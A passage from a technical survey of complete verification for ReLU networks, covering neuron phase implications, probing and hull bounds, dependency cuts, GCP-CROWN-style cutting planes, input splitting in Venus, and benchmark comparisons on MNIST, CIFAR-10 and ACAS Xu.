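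Some conditions involve more than two neurons. If z = y₁ + y₂ − 0.5 and both outputs can independently reach 1, the next neuron must be inactive when both input neurons are inactive, but not when only one is. Serra and Ramalingam (2018), in *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks*, express such conditions as inequalities. If a neuron's constant is zero or negative, the neuron can be active only if at least one neuron with a positive weight into it is active, so its phase variable is at most the sum of those neurons' phase variables. If the constant is positive, the neuron can be inactive only if at least one neuron with a negative weight into it is active. A list of pairwise implications cannot express the first rule when several neurons have positive weights, or the second when several have negative weights.

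### Implications that skip a layer

Comparing only neighbouring layers would save a lot of work if it lost nothing. Botoeva and colleagues state as a lemma that it does lose nothing: any combination of phases that satisfies every implication between consecutive layers also satisfies every implication between layers further apart. A network with one neuron per layer is enough to test this:

- h = max(0, x), with x between −1 and 1
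- p = max(0, h)
- z = 0.5 − p

If the first neuron is inactive, then h = 0, p = 0 and z = 0.5, so the last neuron is active. At x = 1, z = −0.5, so the last neuron is unstable and the implication is informative. But the middle neuron's pre-activation is h, which is never negative, so that neuron is stable. The lemma concerns only implications between unstable neurons, and this network has none between consecutive layers. All four combinations of phases for the first and last neurons therefore satisfy the lemma's condition, including both inactive, which the network can never produce.

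The result does not require p's pre-activation to touch zero. If p = max(0, h + 0.1) and z = 0.6 − p, the middle neuron is always strictly active and the implication still holds. The middle neuron passes on a value that its phase does not determine.

The lemma can also fail when every middle neuron is unstable. Let h, g₁ and g₂ be the ReLU outputs of three separate inputs, each between −1 and 1. The next two layers compute

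- a = max(0, 2h + g₁ − 1.5)
- b = max(0, 2h + g₂ − 1.5)
- z = a + b − 0.5

If the neuron that outputs h is inactive, both a and b are 0 and z is −0.5. The implications from h to a and from h to b are valid, but neither a nor b alone determines the phase of the last neuron. For instance, with h = 0.7, g₁ = 0 and g₂ = 1, a is 0 and z is 0.4. The verifier can chain the implications from h to z only if it also uses the three-neuron condition from Serra and Ramalingam, that z can be positive only if a or b is active.

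Implications between neurons are transitive. If i forces k and k forces j, then i forces j, so a verifier that stores the first two implications does not need to store the third. Comparing only neighbouring layers is therefore safe, but it does not find every implication.

### Probing

In probing, the verifier fixes one unstable neuron in one phase, recomputes the bounds on the rest of the network, and checks which other neurons have become stable. Each newly stable neuron gives an implication, so the verifier does not have to choose which pairs to compare. In the network with one neuron per layer, fixing the first neuron as inactive sets h and p to 0, and a single interval pass shows that z is 0.5. Because the pass carries values forward and not just phases, it finds the implication that comparing neighbouring layers did not.

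The technique is older than neural network verification. *Preprocessing and Probing Techniques for Mixed Integer Programming Problems* investigated the logical consequences of fixing variables in general integer programs. Davis and Wu also draw on solvers for propositional logic, which use similar methods to simplify formulas. They probe every unstable neuron in both phases, with three possible outcomes for each probe:

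- The bounds contradict each other, so the phase is impossible and the neuron must always be in the other phase. Davis and Wu call this a unit lemma.
- The bounds force other neurons into a phase, and the verifier records one implication for each.
- No other neuron becomes stable, and the verifier records no implication.

The results form an implication graph with two points for each unstable neuron, one per phase, and an arrow for each implication. An impossible phase has an arrow to its opposite. *Towards Scalable Complete Verification of Relu Neural Networks via Dependency-based Branching* had already used such a graph in Venus2, the successor to Venus, but built it from the pairwise tests.

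Davis and Wu prove that every recorded fact is true if the bounding method is valid. If fixing one neuron's phase limits another neuron's z to between 0.1 and 0.8, every input that produces that phase gives a z in that range, so the other neuron must be active. As with the pairwise tests, loose bounds can make the verifier miss facts but not record false ones. The verifier can recover some of the missed facts with contrapositives. In the example above, fixing the last neuron as inactive requires p to be at least 0.5, but a forward pass does not carry this back to the first neuron. The contrapositive of the arrow from "first inactive" to "last active" shows that the first neuron must be active whenever the last is inactive.

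A forward pass can miss implications within a layer for a similar reason. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) notes that the bounding library it uses, LiRPA, updates only the layers after a split, although a split also restricts the layers before it. In the running example, a forward pass alone does not change the bounds on z₂ when the first neuron is fixed as active, because z₂ depends directly on the inputs. The active neuron requires x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.1, and x₂ is at most 1, so a backward pass gives x₁ ≥ 0.1. A second forward pass then gives z₂ ≤ −0.1 + 1 − 1.1 = −0.2. The paper's method follows these steps, using linear bounds to tighten the earlier layers and then updating the later ones again.

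Probing every neuron twice is practical only if each probe is short. Davis and Wu implemented probing in two verifiers. In Marabou, each probe runs one pass of the linear bounding method DeepPoly and a feasibility check with the simplex method, which stops after 400 steps. In α,β-CROWN, each probe runs one pass of α-CROWN, reusing relaxation parameters from the start of the run instead of optimising them again.

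More implications hold once some neurons have fixed phases. Botoeva and colleagues therefore run their pairwise tests inside the branches of the search, but the implications found in a branch are guaranteed only under its fixed phases. Davis and Wu instead repeat their probes when no branching decision is active and the verifier has established new phases since the last round, so the new implications hold over the whole input set.

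### Bounds that hold in both phases

Probing can also tighten bounds even when it finds no implication. After probing neuron i in both phases, the verifier has two ranges for every other neuron k. Every input puts neuron i in at least one phase, so the value of neuron k always lies in at least one of the two ranges. The smallest interval that contains both ranges is therefore a valid range for neuron k, whichever phase neuron i is in. Davis and Wu call this the hull bound.

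For the running example, the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.35 on the output y₁ + y₂. If the first neuron is inactive, the output is y₂, which is at most 0.9. If it is active, the second neuron is inactive and the output is y₁, which is also at most 0.9. The hull bound is 0.9, which proves the claim that the output never exceeds 1.

Hull bounds also work where no implication exists, as in the running example with constants of −0.9. Fixing the first neuron as inactive gives an output of at most 1.1. Fixing it as active requires x₁ and x₂ to be at least −0.1, which limits z₂ to between −2 and 0.2. The triangle for the second neuron is then much smaller, and the bound on the output is 1.2. Together, the two probes lower the upper bound to 1.2, from 1.65 with separate triangles.

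The hull bound is valid but not always tighter than the original bound. Common bounding methods are not monotone, so a smaller input range can produce looser output bounds. *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) traces this to how these methods choose a lower limit for each ReLU. They use either y ≥ z or y ≥ 0, whichever leaves the smaller area between the upper and lower limits, and the choice can change when the bounds change.

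If y = max(0, z), then f = y − z is never negative. When z lies between −1 and 1.1, the method uses the lower bound y ≥ z, which gives f ≥ 0. If a split reduces the upper bound on z to 0.9, the method switches to y ≥ 0, which gives only f ≥ −0.9, a worse bound even though the input range is smaller. Keeping the original bound on f as well and using whichever is tighter avoids this problem.

Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) were more cautious in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*. Their method tries out candidate splits before choosing one, and it also merges the bounds from a neuron's two phases into hull bounds. They prove that hull bounds are never looser than the original bounds if the bounding method is monotone. Because α-CROWN is not monotone, they considered it unsound to fix phases with hull bounds in α,β-CROWN and did so only in Marabou. But a hull bound is valid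 even if it is looser than the original bound. If both phases of neuron i give neuron k a positive lower bound, neuron k is active for every input, however the two bounds were computed. Davis and Wu, who both co-wrote the earlier paper, use hull bounds in both Marabou and α,β-CROWN.

### What probing costs and yields

Botoeva and colleagues give the complexity of their pairwise tests as O(k·s²) for a network with k layers of at most s neurons. This is proportional to the number of pairs in the same or neighbouring layers, but each same-layer test also processes s weights, so the total arithmetic grows faster. The Venus2 paper gives a higher estimate of O(s²) per implication, or O(k·s⁴) in total.

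Probing needs two bound passes through the network for each unstable neuron. Suppose a network has six layers of 256 neurons, each neuron reads 256 values, and 50 neurons in each layer are unstable. With interval arithmetic, testing all pairs in the same or neighbouring layers takes about 3.8 million multiplications. Probing takes 600 passes and about 236 million multiplications, roughly 60 times as many, and the linear methods that Davis and Wu use need more work per pass. But probing covers pairs in any two layers and also provides hull bounds.

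The pairwise tests also take noticeable time in practice. Two competing verifiers solved more of the digit-classifier queries within 100 seconds than Venus2 did. The Venus2 paper attributes this to the time needed to build the implication graph and the integer programs, which is worthwhile only on harder queries.

Davis and Wu report how much time probing took and how many bounds it tightened. The first three benchmarks in this table ran in Marabou on ordinary processors, and the other four ran in α,β-CROWN on a GPU:

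| Benchmark | Median probing time | Share of run time | Bounds tightened per neuron probed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 3.83 s | 2.6% | 4.02 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 38.42 s | 19.2% | 2.90 |
| SafeNLP (text processing) | 0.24 s | under 0.1% | 0.03 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Adv (small photographs) | 0.18 s | 0.2% | 0.25 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Mix | 0.29 s | 0.4% | 0.26 |
| CIFAR CNN-B-Adv | 4.12 s | 2.0% | 0.32 |
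| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 2.39 s | 6.0% | 0.35 |

Probing took a small share of the run time on every benchmark except MNIST, where the mean probing time was 135 seconds and the median was 38. Davis and Wu attribute the gap to a few outliers. But given these figures, the slower half of the queries must have taken at least 232 seconds on average. Long probing times were therefore common on this benchmark, and a verifier with a tight time limit might do better to probe only some of the neurons.

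The GPU made each probe much faster. On CIFAR CNN-B-Adv, the verifier probed about 2,300 neurons per query in about four seconds, or roughly one millisecond per pass. On MNIST, Marabou probed about 350 neurons per query, at roughly 0.2 seconds per probe. This is not a direct comparison of the hardware, because the networks are different and Marabou's probes include the simplex check.

The last column gives the number of bounds the hull tightened per probed neuron. Davis and Wu interpret the GPU results to mean that the hull tightened the bounds of 25% to 35% of the unstable neurons. But one probe can tighten several of the counted bounds, so the tightening may be concentrated in fewer probes. On SafeNLP, the hull tightened an average of only three bounds from about 105 probed neurons.

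A tighter bound does not necessarily make verification faster. Davis and colleagues measured the effect of phase fixing in the Marabou verifier by turning it off and keeping the rest of their lookahead method. On NN4Sys, a set of networks for computer systems, Marabou solved 80 queries either way, but the average time rose from 114.9 to 147.6 seconds without phase fixing. On NAP, whose specifications describe patterns of neuron activation, it solved 47 queries either way, and the time fell slightly from 3.7 to 3.3 seconds without phase fixing.

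## Adding implications to the solver as cuts

A verifier can write an implication as a linear inequality between two phase variables and add it to the integer program. The inequality holds for every input in the set, so it does not change the program's answer. But it excludes some fractional values that the linear relaxation would otherwise allow, so it can tighten the bound before any branching. Botoeva and colleagues call such an inequality a dependency cut.

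### The four inequalities

Each type of implication excludes one combination of phases, and one inequality excludes the same combination of 0/1 values:

| Implication | Cut | Effect on the neurons' values |
|---|---|---|
| i active → j inactive | δᵢ + δⱼ ≤ 1 | aᵢ + aⱼ ≤ 1 |
| i inactive → j active | δᵢ + δⱼ ≥ 1 | bᵢ + bⱼ ≤ 1 |
| i active → j active | δᵢ ≤ δⱼ | aᵢ + bⱼ ≤ 1 |
| i inactive → j inactive | δⱼ ≤ δᵢ | bᵢ + aⱼ ≤ 1 |

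In the last column, a = y/u is the neuron's output as a share of its upper bound, and b = (y − z)/(−l) is the corresponding share on the negative side. For an actual ReLU neuron, a is positive only when the neuron is active, and b only when it is inactive. The big-M inequalities require a ≤ δ ≤ 1 − b, and substituting these limits into each cut gives the last column.

The two phase variables together range over a square whose corners are the four 0/1 combinations, and the implication removes one corner. The cut is the diagonal joining the two corners adjacent to the removed one, so no valid linear inequality in these two variables alone can be tighter. The cut removes half of the square's area.

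In the running example, the first neuron being active implies that the second is inactive, so the cut is δ₁ + δ₂ ≤ 1. The big-M encoding already contains y₁ ≤ 0.9δ₁ and y₂ ≤ 0.9δ₂. Adding them gives

y₁ + y₂ ≤ 0.9(δ₁ + δ₂) ≤ 0.9.

Without the cut, the relaxation reached 1.35 by setting both phase variables to 0.75. These add up to 1.5, so the cut excludes that point. The bound falls to 0.9, which proves without branching that the output is at most 1. If the solver does branch and sets δ₁ = 1, the cut immediately forces δ₂ = 0.

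A dependency cut only limits how far both phase variables can rise together, so it does not always tighten the bound. For the output y₁ + y₂ − 0.45x₂, neither ideal cuts nor the dependency cut improves on the triangles' bound of 0.9. The relaxation reaches 0.9 with both phase variables at 0.5, and the cut allows this point because their sum is 1.

### Implications that hold only in one branch

Because Venus runs its tests during the search, an implication it finds may depend on the phases the solver has already fixed. Using such an implication in other branches can produce a false proof.

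To see how, suppose the running example also has a third input x₃ between −1 and 1, and a neuron in an earlier layer whose output h = max(0, x₃) is doubled and added to both z₁ and z₂. (Two always-active neurons can carry x₁ and x₂ forward to the same layer.) If the new neuron is inactive, h is 0 and the original implication holds. If it is active, the other two neurons can both be active. At x₁ = x₂ = x₃ = 1, their outputs are 2.9 and 0.9, which total 3.8.

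Suppose the solver fixes the new neuron as inactive, finds the implication and adds δ₁ + δ₂ ≤ 1 to the whole program. Each output is at most 2.9 times its phase variable, so the solver would wrongly conclude that the total never exceeds 2.9. The cut has removed real inputs from the problem, including the one that gives 3.8.

Botoeva and colleagues avoid this error by adding one term to the cut for each phase that the solver has fixed. Let γ(active) = 1 − δ and γ(inactive) = δ, so that γ is 0 if the neuron is in the stated phase and 1 if it is not. For an implication from phase p of neuron i to phase q of neuron j, their cut is

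γⱼ(q) ≤ γᵢ(p) + Σ δₖ + Σ (1 − δₘ),

where k runs over the neurons fixed as inactive and m over those fixed as active. With no fixed phases, this reduces to the four inequalities in the table. In the example, it becomes

δ₁ + δ₂ ≤ 1 + δ₃,

where δ₃ belongs to the new neuron. For δ₃ = 0, this is the original cut. For δ₃ = 1, it allows both of the other neurons to be active.

Botoeva and colleagues prove that this works in general. If a complete assignment of phases agrees with every fixed phase, all the extra terms are 0 and the cut is equivalent to the implication. If it differs from any fixed phase, the corresponding term is 1, so the right-hand side is at least 1. The left-hand side is never more than 1, so the cut excludes nothing.

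### Why the extra terms weaken a cut

In the relaxation, the extra terms can take fractional values. Suppose the implication in the running example depended on several fixed phases, and the relaxation gave each extra term a value of 0.2:

| Extra terms | Limit on δ₁ + δ₂ | Upper bound on the output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.26 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.35 |

With one extra term, the cut no longer proves that the output is at most 1, and with three it is useless. The solver's bound may be even looser, because the solver also maximises over the extra variables and will raise them unless other constraints prevent it. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, prove the general rule that if one cut of this form uses only some of the phases in another, the shorter cut is strictly stronger.

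Inside the branch where the solver found the implication, every extra term is 0 and the cut has its full strength. But in an ordinary search tree, the cut has no effect in the other branches. Any two separate branches split at some earlier neuron, which is active in one and inactive in the other. The term for that neuron is therefore 1 in the other branch, so the cut holds automatically. Zhou and colleagues observe this about the cuts that their method, BICCOS, learns from closed branches, and they shorten those cuts to make them useful in other branches.

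Venus could drop some of the terms too. If it computes bounds with interval arithmetic, fixing a neuron as active leaves its output range at 0 to u, so this phase cannot have contributed to the implication. The phase of a neuron in a later layer cannot have contributed either, because bounds only propagate forward. Suppose the solver has fixed the new neuron in the example as inactive, along with ten unrelated neurons. Botoeva and colleagues' formula gives a cut with eleven extra terms, but δ₁ + δ₂ ≤ 1 + δ₃ is also valid. The shorter cut applies at full strength whenever the new neuron is inactive, whatever the phases of the other ten.

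### Running the analysis inside the solver

Venus leaves the search itself to Gurobi, a commercial integer-programming solver, and adds cuts through callbacks. A callback is a function that the user supplies and the solver runs at certain points in its search. When Venus runs its dependency analysis in a callback, it follows these steps:

1. Read which phases the solver has fixed in the current subproblem.
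2. Set the output of each neuron fixed as inactive to 0.
3. Recompute the bounds of the remaining neurons.
4. Test pairs of unstable neurons in the same layer and in consecutive layers.
5. Turn each implication into a cut, with the extra terms for the fixed phases, and add it to the program.

Venus adds ideal cuts, which tighten the relaxation of single neurons, through callbacks as well.

Running the full analysis at every callback would take too much time, since a network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons has up to 523,776 pairs to test. Each cut also adds work, because it adds a row to the linear programs the solver solves from then on. Botoeva and colleagues varied the fraction of callbacks that ran the analysis and measured the average run time on 100 images of handwritten digits. Run times were shortest at fractions of 0.00014 to 0.00025, or one callback in roughly 4,000 to 7,000,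 and longer both above and below this range.

This tuning used 100 images from MNIST, the same dataset as the main experiment. The best frequency probably also depends on the network and the solver, because a callback takes longer on a larger network and another solver may run callbacks at different points.

### The 2020 experiments

Botoeva and colleagues compared Venus with three other complete verifiers on image classifiers. NSVerify also translates the problem into an integer program but does not analyze dependencies. Neurify combines symbolic bounds with refinement, and Marabou extends a simplex-based solver.

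The MNIST network had two hidden layers of 512 neurons each. The network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, had three hidden layers of 1,024, 512 and 512 neurons. Each network was tested for local robustness at 100 randomly selected images, with a perturbation radius of 0.05 for MNIST and 0.01 for CIFAR-10. All tools ran on a four-core desktop processor with 16 GB of memory, with time limits of one hour per query and 24 hours per benchmark.

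| Tool | MNIST solved | MNIST total time | CIFAR-10 solved | CIFAR-10 total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venus | 100 | 5,953 s | 100 | 857 s |
| NSVerify | 95 | 26,907 s | 100 | 6,899 s |
| Neurify | 65 | 126,007 s | 76 | 87,178 s |
| Marabou | 0 | 86,400 s | 0 | 86,400 s |

By total time, Venus was 21 times as fast as Neurify on MNIST and 102 times as fast on CIFAR-10, mostly because of how the experiment counted unsolved queries. Neurify ran out of memory on 35 MNIST queries, and the experiment counted each as a full hour, which accounts for 126,000 of Neurify's 126,007 seconds. On the MNIST queries that Venus, NSVerify and Neurify all solved, Neurify averaged 0.11 seconds and Venus 9.10. Venus's advantage over Neurify was therefore that it could solve harder queries.

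The comparison with NSVerify on CIFAR-10 is cleaner because both tools solved every query, and Venus was eight times as fast. On MNIST, Venus was 4.5 times as fast, a figure that includes five NSVerify timeouts.

The MNIST radius was also a demanding choice. When Botoeva and colleagues varied it from 0.01 to 0.2, Venus was slowest between 0.05 and 0.07. Smaller radii are easier because they give tighter bounds, and larger ones because counterexamples are easier to find. Venus averaged under 90 seconds per image at every radius. Botoeva and colleagues did not use dependency analysis on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, where Venus relied on splitting the input.

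### How much the implications contributed

Venus differs from NSVerify in more than its dependency cuts. To separate the effects, Botoeva and colleagues ran the MNIST queries with different parts of Venus enabled. The average in this table covers only the queries that every configuration solved, and the total also includes the unsolved ones:

| Configuration | Queries solved | Average time | Total time |
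|---|---|---|---|
| Plain big-M | 98 | 38.15 s | 13,555 s |
| Input splitting | 98 | 42.58 s | 11,410 s |
| Ideal cuts | 100 | 36.02 s | 6,778 s |
| Input splitting and ideal cuts | 100 | 36.75 s | 8,278 s |
| Inter-layer implications | 99 | 30.06 s | 8,561 s |
| Intra-layer implications | 98 | 33.03 s | 10,427 s |
| Both kinds of implications | 98 | 25.81 s | 9,729 s |
| Everything | 100 | 26.52 s | 5,953 s |

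On the queries that every configuration could solve, intra-layer implications reduced the average time by 13%, inter-layer implications by 21%, and both together by 32%. Ideal cuts reduced it by only 6%.

Total time, however, was about 30% lower with ideal cuts alone than with both kinds of implications together, and ideal cuts solved two more queries. Each unsolved query adds 3,600 seconds to the total, so two timeouts account for 7,200 of the 9,729 seconds for the implications. The averages therefore reflect the time that implications saved on typical queries, while the totals depend heavily on a few hard queries where ideal cuts did better.

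All the differences in solved queries come from about three queries out of 100, which is too few to conclude much more. Inter-layer implications alone solved one more query than both kinds together, perhaps because the additional cuts slowed the solver or changed the course of its search.

With everything enabled, Venus solved all 100 queries and had the lowest total time, though its average on the common queries was slightly higher than with implications alone. Botoeva and colleagues did not report a run with implications and ideal cuts but no input splitting. That combination might have done better still, because splitting raised the average time both on its own and when added to ideal cuts.

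In the ablation, Venus with plain big-M took about half as long in total as NSVerify on the same queries. Cuts and splitting then reduced the total by another factor of 2.3. Other differences between the tools therefore contributed a factor of about 2 to the 4.5-fold speed-up, nearly as much as cuts and splitting.

### Cuts in GPU bound propagation

Dependency cuts are easy to add to an integer program, but the fastest verifiers use bound propagation on GPUs instead of integer-programming solvers. These verifiers normally use the triangle relaxation, which eliminates the phase variables, so the variables in a cut such as δ₁ + δ₂ ≤ 1 are no longer in the problem.

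Zhang and colleagues removed this obstacle in 2022 with GCP-CROWN. They noticed that a general integer-programming solver, given tight initial bounds, could quickly solve some queries on which specialised verifiers timed out. The solver explored far fewer branches because it generated strong cuts first. GCP-CROWN keeps the phase variables in the relaxation and accepts any linear inequality over the pre-activations, outputs and phase variables of any combination of layers.

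The method gives each cut a multiplier β ≥ 0, known as a dual variable, and moves the cut into the quantity to be bounded. For the running example, this means finding an upper bound on

y₁ + y₂ + β(1 − δ₁ − δ₂).

The added term is never negative for an actual input, so any upper bound on this expression is also an upper bound on the output. The cut is no longer a constraint linking the two neurons, so the verifier can bound each neuron's contribution separately.

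For β between 0 and 0.9, the big-M inequalities limit yᵢ − βδᵢ to at most (0.9 − β)(zᵢ + 3.1)/4. Adding this for both neurons, with z₁ + z₂ at most −0.2, gives 1.5(0.9 − β). With the remaining β, the full bound is

1.35 − 0.5β.

At β = 0, this is the triangle bound of 1.35. Any β above 0.7 proves the claim, and β = 0.9 gives the best bound, 0.9. Increasing β further raises the bound again. Every non-negative β gives a valid bound, so the verifier can adjust β by gradient steps and stop at any time. Zhang and colleagues used 20 steps.

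The full method has several kinds of dual variables. Each cut has a β. Each unstable neuron has an α, which sets the slope of the neuron's lower bound between 0 (the slope of y ≥ 0) and 1 (the slope of y ≥ z). Two more variables, γ and π, weight the big-M inequalities y ≤ uδ and y ≤ z − l(1 − δ). GCP-CROWN calculates γ and π directly from the other values, so it only optimises α and β. This keeps the computation fast, but the resulting bound can be slightly weaker than the exact optimum of the linear program.

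In the example, the slope π of each neuron's upper limit is (0.9 − β)/4, so it falls from 0.225 to 0 as β rises from 0 to 0.9. Implementers may want to check the sign of β in this formula, because Zhang and colleagues' main theorem has a plus where their lemma implies a minus. Zhou and colleagues print the formula with the minus.

### Where GCP-CROWN's cuts came from

Zhang and colleagues took their cuts from CPLEX, another commercial solver, instead of searching for implications. They used CPLEX because Gurobi could not export its cuts. They turned off branching in CPLEX so that it would only generate cuts for the original problem, before any phase was fixed. These cuts were therefore valid in every branch and needed no extra terms. CPLEX ran on the CPU while the verifier branched on the GPU, and the verifier added new cuts as they became available.

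The 39 hard queries examined from the oval21 benchmark, which uses CIFAR-10 classifiers, received an average of 1,683 cuts each. The cuts raised the average initial lower bound of −2.54 by 0.51 and proved four queries without branching. All 65,647 cuts contained at least one phase variable, and 99.5% involved several layers.

However, 65,197 of the cuts also contained at least one network input. At most 450 (0.7%) could have been dependency cuts in Venus's sense, which contain only phase variables. GCP-CROWN's results are therefore good evidence for cuts that use phase variables, but they provide little evidence about pairwise implications in particular.

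### What the solver's cuts achieved

The largest improvements were on oval20, an earlier benchmark with 100 queries on each of three CIFAR-10 networks. Without cuts, GCP-CROWN is the same as β-CROWN, its predecessor, so the comparison isolates the cuts and the changes that Zhang and colleagues made to the search order:

| Network | β-CROWN: branches | β-CROWN: mean time | GCP-CROWN: branches | GCP-CROWN: mean time |
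|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 208,018 | 118.23 s | 2,581 | 4.07 s |
| Wide | 116,913 | 78.32 s | 2,095 | 3.02 s |
| Deep | 41 | 5.69 s | 111 | 3.87 s |

GCP-CROWN solved all 300 queries, while β-CROWN timed out on three for the Base network and two for the Wide one. Each timeout counted as an hour. Without the timeouts, β-CROWN's mean times would be about 10.5 and 6.4 seconds, so those five queries account for most of the difference in the averages. On oval21, GCP-CROWN verified 23 of the 27 queries for which an attack found no counterexample. Venus2 verified 17, and the best tools in the 2021 competition verified 11.

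Zhou and colleagues later reran β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN on seven mostly adversarially trained classifiers, with 200 images each and a limit of 200 seconds. The table gives the percentage of images verified on the five networks for which they also list results from Venus2:

| Network | Venus2 | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-A-Adv | 35.5 | 71.0 | 70.5 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Adv | 47.5 | 45.5 | 48.5 | 50.0 |
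| CIFAR CNN-A-Adv-4 | 47.5 | 46.5 | 48.0 | 49.5 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Mix | 33.5 | 42.5 | 47.5 | 53.0 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Mix-4 | 49.0 | 51.0 | 54.5 | 57.5 |

The solver's cuts improved on β-CROWN for all four CIFAR networks. Venus2, which still used an integer-programming solver, also beat β-CROWN on two of them but fell far behind on the MNIST network.

The solver's cuts did not help on larger networks. For classifiers with 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters, GCP-CROWN verified 119 queries on the cifar100 benchmark, the same number as β-CROWN, and 134 on tinyimagenet, one fewer than β-CROWN. Zhou and colleagues explain that the integer program grows with the network, so the solver may not return any cuts before the time limit.

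### Cuts in current verifiers

Zhou and colleagues also had to correct GCP-CROWN's original formulation, which did not account for phase variables that branching had already fixed and could therefore give incorrect results. For example, in a branch where δ₁ = 1, the cut δ₁ + δ₂ ≥ 1 should require only δ₂ ≥ 0. Deleting δ₁ from the cut would leave δ₂ ≥ 1, which wrongly forces the second neuron to be active. The extended method inserts the fixed values when it computes the bound, so all branches can share one list of cuts.

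*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, used the cutting-plane methods GCP-CROWN and BICCOS to tighten its bounds. The cuts no longer have to come from an integer-programming solver, which removes the main obstacle to using them on large networks.

Davis and Wu instead store pairwise implications as logical clauses and pass them to a solver for propositional logic. When the search enters a new subproblem, this solver checks whether the fixed phases contradict the implications. If they do, the verifier discards the subproblem without computing any bounds. Otherwise, it fixes every other phase that follows from the implications. The implications hold over the whole input set, so they need no extra terms.

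A logical clause is quick to check, but it acts only on phases that the search has already fixed. In the running example, the clause "not both active" leaves the bound at 1.35 until the verifier splits on one of the neurons. The inequality δ₁ + δ₂ ≤ 1 lowers the bound to 0.9 before the first split.

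## Splitting the input domain

The bounds, implications and cuts described so far apply to one fixed input box. Splitting the box tightens the bounds. Under interval arithmetic, halving one input's range halves that input's contribution to the range of each first-layer pre-activation. In the running example, z₁ runs from −3.1 to 0.9 over the full box. If x₁ is at most 0, z₁ runs only from −3.1 to −0.1, so the first neuron is stable. The gains add up in deeper layers, because the incoming ranges are narrower and the triangles of the remaining unstable neurons are smaller.

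Splitting a box can also reveal implications that hold over part of it but not all of it. If x₂ ranged from −1 to 3, both neurons could be active at once. Halving that range would give the original box, where they can't both be active, as one of the two parts. An implication that holds over a box also holds over every part of it, but it becomes useless once splitting makes one of its neurons stable.

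### How Venus chooses an input

In Venus, Botoeva and colleagues measure progress by the stability ratio, the share of the network's neurons that are stable over a given box. To choose a split, Venus bisects the range of each input in turn, computes the stability ratio of both halves and averages the two. It then splits the input with the highest average and repeats the procedure on each half. Each choice requires computing two sets of bounds per input, which means 10 sets for a network with five inputs and 1,568 for one that reads a 28-by-28-pixel image.

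*Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* provides some direct evidence that neuron stability affects how hard a query is to verify. Its tool, ReluSplitter, makes stable neurons unstable without changing the correct answer to the query, and the modified queries can be significantly harder for leading verifiers.

But two splits with the same average can differ a lot in value, as in the running example:

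| Split | Half | Stable neurons | Upper bound on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ at 0 | x₁ ≤ 0 | 1 of 2 | 0.9 |
| x₁ at 0 | x₁ ≥ 0 | 1 of 2 | 0.9 |
| x₂ at 0 | x₂ ≤ 0 | 2 of 2 | 0 |
| x₂ at 0 | x₂ ≥ 0 | 0 of 2 | 1.2 |

Both splits have an average stability ratio of 0.5, so the heuristic scores them equally. Splitting x₁ proves that the output is at most 1, because only one neuron can be active in each half and it contributes at most 0.9. Splitting x₂ leaves one half unproved. In that half, each z lies between −2.1 and 0.9, and the triangle relaxations give y₁ + y₂ ≤ 0.6 + 0.6x₂, which reaches 1.2 at x₂ = 1.

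The average does not reflect how the unstable neurons are distributed between the halves. Suppose one split of a larger network's input domain leaves 50 unstable neurons in each half, while another leaves none in one half and 100 in the other. The averages are equal, but the first split leaves 2⁵¹ combinations of phases in total and the second about 2¹⁰⁰. Botoeva and colleagues describe the chosen input as the one that shrinks the search space most on average, which is true for the number of unstable neurons but not for the total number of combinations. The ratio also does not account for how much each neuron affects the output.

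A dependency cut can make up for the worse choice of split here. In the half where x₂ ≥ 0, the two neurons still cannot both be active, so adding the cut δ₁ + δ₂ ≤ 1 lowers the bound from 1.2 to 0.9.

### When Venus stops splitting

Venus eventually stops splitting and passes each remaining box to the integer-programming solver. To decide when, it gives a subproblem p at depth d the score

score(p, d) = (R(p) − R(P)) / d^(1/m),

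where R is the stability ratio, P is the original problem and m is a parameter. The original problem has depth 1. Venus carries out a split only if the average score of the two halves, at depth d + 1, is higher than the score of p.

The original problem always scores 0, so Venus makes the first split whenever it raises the average ratio at all. After that, if g is the gain in stability ratio so far, the average gain after the split must be more than

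g × ((d + 1)/d)^(1/m).

A large m brings this factor closer to 1, which encourages splitting. At depth 2, the gain must grow by 2% if m = 20 and by 11% if m = 4. Between depths 2 and 20, it must grow by 12% in total if m = 20 and by 78% if m = 4. Botoeva and colleagues recommend a large m for networks with few inputs and a small m for those with many.

The required growth also shrinks with depth, to 0.2% at depth 20 if m = 20, so the score alone may not stop the splitting. Venus therefore also stops splitting a box once its stability ratio is above a cut-off, whatever its score. For the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have 300 ReLU neurons, the cut-off was 0.7 and m was 20, so a box could go to the solver once fewer than 90 neurons were unstable. For the image classifiers, the cut-off was 0.4 and m was 4.

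Neither rule checks whether the bounds already prove the property. With the ACAS Xu settings, Venus would split both halves of the running example again after splitting x₁, although the bound of 0.9 is already enough. A verifier could avoid this by checking the output bound before each split.

In Venus, splitting and solving run in parallel. Splitter processes put finished boxes in a queue, and worker processes take them out and solve an integer program for each. Venus stops and returns "no" if any box contains a counterexample, and returns "yes" only after every box has passed.

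### Venus on ACAS Xu

The ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, which makes them good candidates for splitting. Botoeva and colleagues ran 172 queries on them. The averages in the last column cover the 152 queries that Venus, Neurify and Marabou all solved:

| Tool | Queries solved | Total time | Average on common queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venus | 170 | 19,643 s | 36.4 s |
| Neurify | 167 | 23,629 s | 16.8 s |
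| Marabou | 156 | 140,917 s | 498.3 s |
| NSVerify | 6 | 86,400 s | – |

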